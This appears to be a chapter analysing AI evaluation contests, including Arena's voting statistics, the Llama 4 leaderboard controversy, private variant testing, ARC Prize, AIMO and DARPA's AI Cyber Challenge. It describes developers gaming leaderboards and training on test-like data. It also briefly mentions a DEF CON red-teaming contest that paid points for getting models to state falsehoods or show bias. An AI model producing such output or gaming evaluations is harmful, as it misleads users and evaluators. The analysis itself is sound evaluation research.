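The largest contest that still relies on human judges is Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the one they prefer. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. Voters know that both answers come from machines, so the models don't have to pass for human.

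In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the votes at more than 10 million that month. Even the lower figure is over 100,000 times the 80 verdicts of the 1991 Loebner contest.

### From a vote to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a 2026 study of Arena's voters, describes how a vote works:

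1. The visitor types a prompt on any subject.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B".
3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A or for B, calls it a tie, or rejects both answers as bad.
4. The site reveals the models' names.

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model *i* a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers *i* to *j* is

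P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Arena then converts them to scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If *R* is a model's score, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
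| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Suppose models A, B and C score 1,500, 1,400 and 1,300. Voters should prefer A to B 64 per cent of the time, B to C 64 per cent of the time, and A to C 76 per cent of the time, even if the site has never shown A and C together. Predicting results for untested pairs saves many votes, but it assumes the transitivity that Loebner doubted in human judges and that Mitropolsky and colleagues often failed to find in machine judges.

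### What Arena does better than the Loebner Prize

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on Arena's leaderboard, under the rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Against evenly matched opponents, 1,000 votes give a 95 per cent interval of about 22 rating points either way, or about three percentage points in the expected win rate. With twelve judges in 2008, the 95 per cent interval for the share of judges Elbot would fool ran from 9 to 53 per cent.

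Arena also publishes this uncertainty as a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Suppose that A's interval runs from 1,490 to 1,510, B's from 1,478 to 1,498 and C's from 1,465 to 1,475. A and B overlap, so each could be first or second, but C can only be third. The Loebner organisers, by contrast, gave the medal to whoever came top, however small the margin.

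Voters can ask about anything, and many presumably ask about something they need. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula can try both answers and see which one works. A Loebner judge didn't need a program's replies for anything and could only form an impression of them.

Large samples do not help if badly distributed. University of Michigan (2025) describes a comparison of ranking systems in which Bradley-Terry scores could be accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. That same month, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began giving less weight to common comparisons and more to rare ones, which widened the confidence intervals and left more models tied.

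### Voters without a test or an answer key

Arena does not test its voters and cannot check their votes against a correct answer, but it does filter out some bad votes. In 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns and strengthened its filter for conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name. It also limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about a tenth of all votes.

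Some biases affect ordinary voters too. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines how voters' standards rise over time, using the fact that many models on the site stay the same for months while new people keep judging them. Stricter voters judge both answers more harshly, so the ranking may not change much, but a model's approval can fall without the model getting any worse.

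### Long answers and bullet points

Voters also tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content. It added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length feature starts from

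(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A difference of 20 tokens, divided by the combined length of the two answers, is only 0.02 if the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 40 and 20.

The calculation estimates a coefficient for each feature along with the models' scores. The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56 per cent of votes between equally good models, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points.

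The adjustment changed some ranks a great deal:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that the Llama model rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had much clearer results. Both had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much of their advantage came from features that a developer can add without making a model more capable, like the tricks in the effort model.

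But an answer may be long because it explains each step, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials. The adjustment also covers only the features on its list, so it would miss flattery or a confident tone. In August 2025 Arena stopped using the adjustment by default on the leaderboard for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

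### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but Willison admits in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he missed it.

The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. The released model, when the site tested it, ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put it in 32nd place.

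Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement that Willison quotes, the operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and they promised to change their policies.

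Mauldin had given Julia a contest mode for much the same reason, but the consequences were more serious for Llama 4 because developers use the leaderboard to choose models. Anybody who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one voters had ranked. Style may not explain the whole drop of thirty places, since the two versions could have differed in other ways.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

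Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's policies favoured a few large companies. They used records of about two million comparisons and examined 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Chatbot Arena. It reports 27 unnamed variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main site between January and March 2025. A developer could see each variant's score and publish only the best one.

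Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants raises the score even if all the variants are identical. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model and each gets 1,000 votes. Each score will have a random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-scoring copy will look about 17 points better than it is. With 27 copies, the figure is about 22 points.

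Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of their own Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. This is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagreed far more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues also simulated testing many variants, but their paper gives two different results. In one passage, testing ten variants gains about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 gains about 50. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It calculated that a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that new votes would gradually remove even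 that.

Arena's figure is reasonable if luck is the only factor. With 3,000 votes per variant, the random error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points is possible only if voters really like some variants much better than others. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of their larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. More votes would not remove a real difference like that.

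Arena considers the gains from testing many variants of a model legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Its argument holds if voters reward only quality, since choosing the highest-scoring of 27 variants then gives the public a better model. But if voters also reward length and emoticons, the developer will be selecting for those as well.

Singh and colleagues also called the testing policy undisclosed. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories, but this does not prove Arena would have refused to test any. Large companies may have had more variants to test and known more about the policy.

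### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers whose models appear often also collect more of visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. On some days a single model from either company took part in 34 per cent of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience.

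Arena also disputed the share of open models, which it put at 40.9 per cent rather than the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the paper. Singh and colleagues report 29.7 per cent for models whose weights anybody can download and another 8.9 per cent for fully open-source ones. The total of 38.6 per cent is close to Arena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

To measure how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena. They tested these on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B and chose between them. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

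| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that testing on a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge differs from live voting. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results agree very closely with the leaderboard's, but the agreement might be weaker for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on such data helps a model answer similar prompts without adding to its academic knowledge, but it does not show that the win rate among human voters would also double.

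Even live prompts are partly predictable. About 7 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. The mix does change over longer periods, though. The share written in English fell from over 80 per cent in April 2023 to nearly 50 per cent by January 2025.

A change in the tasks voters set can distort the ranking when models leave the site. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues had model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on one task and only 20 per cent on another. If D left before voters moved to the second task, B kept its wins and never faced D on the task where D was stronger, which changed the final order of the four simulated models. Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing, although the official list of retired models had only 47.

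### Rules and money in 2026

Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Its April 2026 rules also address the Llama 4 case by requiring a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the tested model. Arena removes the model if the released version is different.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result from private testing and to set a limit, such as three variants at a time. Arena's 2026 rules still let developers test several variants privately, without limiting how many, and Arena reports the results only to the developer. If a company releases a model it has tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but the company keeps the advantage of having picked the variant that voters liked best. Arena also shares conversations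 from these tests with the developer.

The rules also let a developer choose the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the visitor's question. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, changing the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The effect may be much smaller on Arena because its voters are not looking for a human, but a developer still has an incentive to find a prompt that voters like.

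Some companies on the leaderboard are now Arena's customers. In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed analyses of model performance to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 these sales were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

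Unlike Loebner, who paid his entrants, Arena takes money from some of its entrants, so it now has a financial reason to keep the largest developers happy. This does not show that any company has bought a better rank. Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data so that outsiders can check the scores, but they cannot check the private tests in the same way.

### Whether voters prefer correct answers

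*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with the judgements of expert raters. Although the researchers ran the site themselves, this is still evidence that the votes are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that they are correct, because experts may also prefer the longer or better-organised of two answers.

In July 2026 Arena compared votes with factual accuracy more directly. It took about 130,000 comparisons from its main text leaderboard and extracted the claims that could be checked on the web. AI systems then searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won on factuality, and Arena calculated a second set of scores from these results.

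The two sets of scores had only a weak positive correlation. Arena called them "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's score in one does little to predict its score in the other. Most of the models that voters liked best fell when factuality counted for more. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, while OpenAI's models rose or stayed level.

About 87 per cent of the claims in text answers were true, and the average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. A voter who asks about an unfamiliar subject is unlikely to notice the error.

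The votes still have some value despite the low correlation, because an answer can be accurate but useless. A model that refuses every question makes no false claims, and voters rightly dislike it. Arena's combined ranking therefore weights votes at 75 per cent and factuality at 25 per cent. This ranking is optional, and visitors see the one without factuality scores unless they change the setting. The AI fact-checkers can also make mistakes, although Arena says it calibrated them against claims with verified answers.

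Other sites have applied the same voting method to specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) collects blind votes on complete data science reports, along with the voters' reasons and objective measurements of how the analysis ran. It also mentions Copilot Arena, where programmers compare suggested code while they work, and SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature. Voters on these sites are more likely to know the subject than voters on a general site, and programmers can at least run the code.

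Arena has started to rely less on new votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it introduced a ranking produced by AI systems trained on millions of past votes. This is presumably much cheaper than asking people, but a system that predicts votes will tend to reproduce the voters' mistakes.

Arena's leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, instead uses signs of whether the work succeeded, such as whether the user downloaded the files or had to try again. These measures can also be flawed. Until September 2026, the score for following corrections counted only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made no mistakes therefore got no credit, and making more mistakes gave a model more chances to score. Arena changed the formula to count every turn it could judge, so getting something right the first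 time now raises the score.

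## Capability competitions scored against hidden answers

Arena's voters have no answer key, so a false answer can win their votes. Other competitions have an answer key and keep it secret. Entrants submit a program, the organisers run it on problems they have kept hidden from the entrants, and a computer counts the correct answers. The Message Understanding Conferences and the Winograd Schema Challenge worked much the same way, but recent competitions offer far more money and the largest attract thousands of teams.

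The ARC Prize uses abstract puzzles, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize uses unpublished mathematics problems, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, used real software with planted flaws.

### The rules and the faults they address

| Rule | Example | Fault of the Loebner Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A stated task | Fill in the missing grid of a puzzle | Each judge decided what "human" meant |
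| A hidden test set | 120 puzzles that entrants never see | Entrants prepared replies from old transcripts |
| Automatic scoring | Every cell of the grid must match | Rankings could change with the panel |
| Limits on computing | Four graphics processors and no internet | Hardly a problem at the time |
| A threshold for the main prize | 85 per cent correct | Somebody won every year, and the ranking had no fixed scale |
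| Publication of winning methods | Winners release their code | Rivals had to guess how a program worked |

Limits on computing matter more now than they did for programs like ELIZA, which needed very little. Without a limit, an entrant could have a language model attempt each problem thousands of times, and the prize might go to whoever spent the most.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes how the ARC Prize applied these rules in 2025. Entries ran offline on the servers of Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions, and were tested on 240 new puzzles. After each submission, Kaggle published the entry's score on 120 of them, the "semi-private" set. The final standings depended on the other 120, and entrants learned those scores only after releasing their solutions.

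The second set of puzzles removes most of the luck that comes from entering repeatedly. Teams averaged about ten entries that year. Suppose a team submits ten programs that would each solve 24 per cent of such puzzles in the long run. A score on 120 puzzles has a random error of about 4 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 6 points too high. That luck does not carry over to the same program's score on the private set.

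The organisers offered $700,000 for reaching 85 per cent. Like Loebner, they also guaranteed yearly prizes, but theirs were larger, totalling $125,000, with $75,000 for papers and $50,000 for top scores. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won $50,000 for a paper about a very small network that solved only 8 per cent of the puzzles, while the top-scoring team won $25,000. The paper prize rewards the kind of work that Shieber's da Vinci prize would not have rewarded, though a panel has to choose the papers.

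ARC Prize requires official competitors to share their methods, and in 2026 it added two milestone prizes for the best open-source solutions partway through the contest. Publication helps later entrants. The 2025 winners built on the code of the ARChitects, the team that had won the year before.

### A puzzle, worked through

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, usually three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to produce the output for a new grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours.

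Here is a much easier, invented example, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

| Row | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 7 0 0 0 |
| Middle | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 3 3 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| Bottom | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 3 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 5 5 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

The rule that fits both examples is to paint the shape in whatever colour is in the corner, then clear the corner. The first example alone would also fit a rule of painting the shape in colour 3 and clearing the corner, but in the second example the shape turns to 5. The answer to the test is 0 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 7 7 7 in the middle and 0 0 7 0 at the bottom.

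Someone who knew the grid's size and filled in its twelve cells at random would have a one in 10¹² chance of being right. A program that changes the subject scores nothing. Each real puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot reuse the last answer.

### From 20 to 91 per cent

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the history of the contests up to 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December 2026.

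| Year | Test | Teams | Best score on private problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 1,455 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 in both 2026 contests | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 (games) | as above | 72.56% |

Yi-Chia Chen's system won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, and three other teams also passed the original standard of 85 per cent. Because this was the last year of ARC-AGI-2, the organisers had announced that they would give the main prize to the top score whether or not it reached that standard. This rule guaranteed a winner, as Loebner's did, but the four teams' scores made it unnecessary.

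With 120 puzzles, the 95 per cent interval for a score of 91.25 per cent runs from about 85 to 95 per cent, so the winner's long-run accuracy almost certainly met the standard too. The long-run accuracy of a team that scored 86 per cent might not have met it.

The organisers describe the puzzles as 100 per cent solvable by humans, which means that at least two people solved each one. The average test-taker scored 60 per cent, according to The Decoder, so the winning program did much better than a typical human.

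### Engineering tricks

Shieber complained that entrants in the Message Understanding Conferences moved towards shallow methods that happened to score well. The first ARC contest fits that description. The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations by brute force until one fitted the examples, and similar programs dominated for the next three years.

The top scores in 2024 and 2025 came from a method called test-time training, which is harder to dismiss. The program trains further on the examples in each puzzle before answering, so it is at least learning something from them. But the 2025 winners also used a lot of artificial training data, which is preparation for one puzzle format.

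*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading 2026 entry. Several copies of an open language model each write and test a program for the puzzle, and another step checks and revises the results. The model has 176 billion parameters, so to fit it on the permitted hardware, Frieder had to remove some parts and compress others to three bits per number. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many separate choices rather than any single one.

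Much of this is engineering in Shieber's sense, and much of it was needed only because of the hardware limit. It can still be useful to the many people who would like to run a large model on a small computer. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85 per cent, while matching human efficiency would take new science. By their standard, the success of four teams that year is mostly evidence of good engineering.

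### Practice, leaks and money

Entrants who cannot memorise the answers to a hidden test set can still practise on similar problems. When ARC's organisers tested Google's Gemini 3, they gave it grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in ARC's colour code. The organisers concluded that the model's training had included plenty of ARC data. They could not tell whether this was deliberate, or how much it had raised the score.

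Developers can train a model on puzzles very like the hidden ones even if nobody leaks any. They can have the model generate puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on millions of the results. This works if the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough.

Another risk with the semi-private set is that a company could in principle keep the puzzles, because the organisers have to send them over the internet to test its commercial model. The organisers therefore use the fully private set only for the contest itself.

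Entrants can also raise their scores by paying for more computing. In late 2025 the company Poetiq added software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its own answers. The model's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 31 to 54 per cent, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. At that price, 120 puzzles would cost about $3,700. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the computing budget for contest entries as $50 for the same number of puzzles.

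### Games without instructions

The organisers responded to the practice problem by changing the test. ARC-AGI-3, which they released in March 2026, consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The designers made the hidden games harder and gave them different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less.

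The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

level score = (actions a good human needed ÷ actions the program needed)²

with an upper limit for programs that beat the human. The human figure comes from slightly above the middle of the people who finished the level. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. A program that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent. One that matches the human on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 67 per cent.

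A low score can therefore mean that a program failed to finish levels, or only that it took too many actions to finish them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on the hidden games in July 2026. A program that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the human would get about the same score.

Scores on the public games were a poor guide. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to write harnesses, the software that passes a model its observations and stores its notes. The researchers used three public games to write them, and the harnesses were then tested on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0 with or without the harness.

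Other developers reported similarly large gains on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on its own and 85.1 per cent with added software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report just under 99 per cent for two Claude models. They ran the cheaper model first, tried the stronger one on any game where the first scored below 80, and kept the better result. Part of the gain from keeping the better result is luck, as with the private variants on Arena.

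The foundation's official leaderboard excludes both public games and harnesses built for the test, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official setup held GPT-5.6 Sol back by not letting it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. By September the organisers were reporting results for both their standard setup and a "provider adapter" that preserves this reasoning. The table combines figures from Faisal and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

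| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter nearly doubles Gemini's score, about as large an effect as the persona had on GPT-4.5. The adapter is easier to defend, since a person playing the game would also remember what they had just worked out. The better score doesn't depend on spending more, since GPT-6 Astra's run cost $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. But anyone asking which model is best has to specify the setup, because Claude leads in one column and has no figure in the other.

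None of these commercial results counts towards the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers to the first eligible agent to score 100 per cent. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), contest entries must run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. The best entry scored 72.56 per cent, so the prize remains unclaimed.

ARC-AGI-1 stayed useful from 2019 to 2024. The best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and 99.9 per cent by early September. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Replacing a test once programs have solved it keeps the contest informative. But the designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI cannot, so AI's first scores on every new version are low by design.

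### Mathematics with a number for an answer

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023, uses original problems in the style of school olympiads. Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark it. If the answers range from 0 to 999, a random guess has one chance in a thousand of being right. The problems have to be new because solutions to old ones are widely available online.

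A forum discussion, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), describes the third contest as it stood on 1 December 2025. The best entry had solved 38 of 50 problems with a model of limited size. First place was worth about $270,000, and a team that solved 47 could win about $1.6 million. With only 50 problems, a score of 38 (76 per cent) has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 86 per cent, so two teams a few problems apart may be equally good.

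By then, as Chollet and colleagues mention, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The prize therefore tested how much of that ability an open model could provide on modest hardware, and no longer whether AI could do olympiad mathematics. This narrower question is still useful to anyone who cannot afford the largest models. The limits also kept the goal just out of reach, as Shieber thought a good prize should.

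When entries are scored only against a key of numerical answers, a correct guess earns as much as a proof. A program might work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and submit the right number without proving that the pattern holds. That would earn few marks at a human olympiad.

Marking proofs usually means bringing back human judges. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) gave several AI systems ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research, and published referees' reports on the solutions. The best system solved six, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported that June in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. That headline soon went out of date. Faisal notes that by December the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike the Loebner judges, the referees were checking whether an argument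 was correct, and other mathematicians can read and check their reports.

### Planted flaws in real software

DARPA, which had also funded the Message Understanding Conferences, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, explains that teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. DARPA planted the flaws, so it had an answer key that the teams could not look up. According to DARPA's 2024 announcement, a public algorithm determined the scores, and finalists had to agree to release their systems.

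Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven competed in the final a year later. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the systems in the final were given 54 million lines of code, and each team had four hours of cloud computing.

| All teams together | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

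The counts are consistent across reports, but the percentages are not, because even an objective score depends on the chosen denominator. DARPA says teams found 86 per cent of the flaws and repaired 68 per cent in the final, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal. The final's figures fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, which lowers the shares to 77 and 61 per cent. DARPA also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but teams repaired 43 of the 54 they identified, which is 80 per cent.

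By any of these figures, the systems improved a great deal in a year. The final used different software, so part of the improvement may come from flaws that were easier to find. But only seven teams competed in the final, and they found more than twice as many flaws as the 42 teams in the semifinal.

The organisers also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. The slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be demonstrating a flaw, repairing one, assessing a report or a combination of these. Several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team repaired. A single team would have spent less but would probably have repaired fewer flaws.

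Shieber's warning about tricks matters much less here than for ARC. A shortcut that repairs a flaw in software that hospitals use makes the hospitals safer, even if the method is shallow. Nobody needs a completed ARC grid, so a shortcut that works only on ARC grids is useless outside the contest.

### Whether a score predicts anything else

An answer key can establish that an answer is correct, but not that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its designers intended. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines construct validity in a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. A model that does well on a test of "intelligence" with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the test's validity is low, the score may be irrelevant or misleading. According to the review, weak links between a task and the ability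 it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected research. The review includes a checklist for benchmark designers.

A high ARC score can be a poor guide to ability at other tasks. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch for the contest, scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31 per cent without added software. The smaller model can presumably do little except solve grids, while Gemini can also write programs and answer questions on almost any subject.

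Low scores can mislead as well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI says it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The test's setup partly explains the low score. Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. The designers intended them to test reasoning, and they cite the 97.1 per cent result as proof that models can perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, governs the results.

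The foundation has a reasonable reply to some of this. It points out that ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low as language models grew larger, then rose sharply in late 2024 with the first models trained to reason at length, which later proved useful for programming and much else. A jump in the score did coincide with a real change in general-purpose models, but this evidence would not support a claim about a program built to win the prize.

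DARPA checked the contest's scores directly by trying the entrants on the work the contest was supposed to represent. After the final, it offered $1.4 million in further prizes to finalists who used their systems on important open-source software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 real vulnerabilities by the time the programme ended in March 2026. This is better evidence of usefulness than any percentage from the contest, but because the flaws weren't planted, nobody knows how many the systems missed.

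## Safety competitions and the search for failures

Every flaw that the AI Cyber Challenge finalists repaired was a gain, regardless of how many others they missed. In a safety competition, however, the missed flaws are the main worry. Entrants can prove that a system fails by making it fail, but if none of them succeeds, the system may be safe or they may not have searched well enough.

*The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) describes a contest from the mid-1980s in which the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to decipher it. Nobody won, yet cryptographers have broken FEAL repeatedly and agree that it was badly flawed. Schneier, a cryptographer, compares such contests to offering $10,000 to anyone who can steal a book from his house. If the book is still there when the offer ends, the house isn't necessarily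 secure, because perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer.

What we learn from an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the chance beforehand that a system has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance that the search would find the flaw if it exists. If the search finds nothing,

chance of a flaw = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table starts from an even chance of a flaw.

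| Chance that the search would find a flaw | Chance of a flaw after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

After a weak search, we know almost as little as before. Organisers seldom know *d*, so they can't tell which row applies to them.

### Paying the questioner

The Loebner Prize paid the programmers, and the judges gained nothing by exposing a program. In a red-teaming contest, people search for inputs that make a system fail or misbehave, and the organisers reward those who succeed. KQED reported that contestants at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

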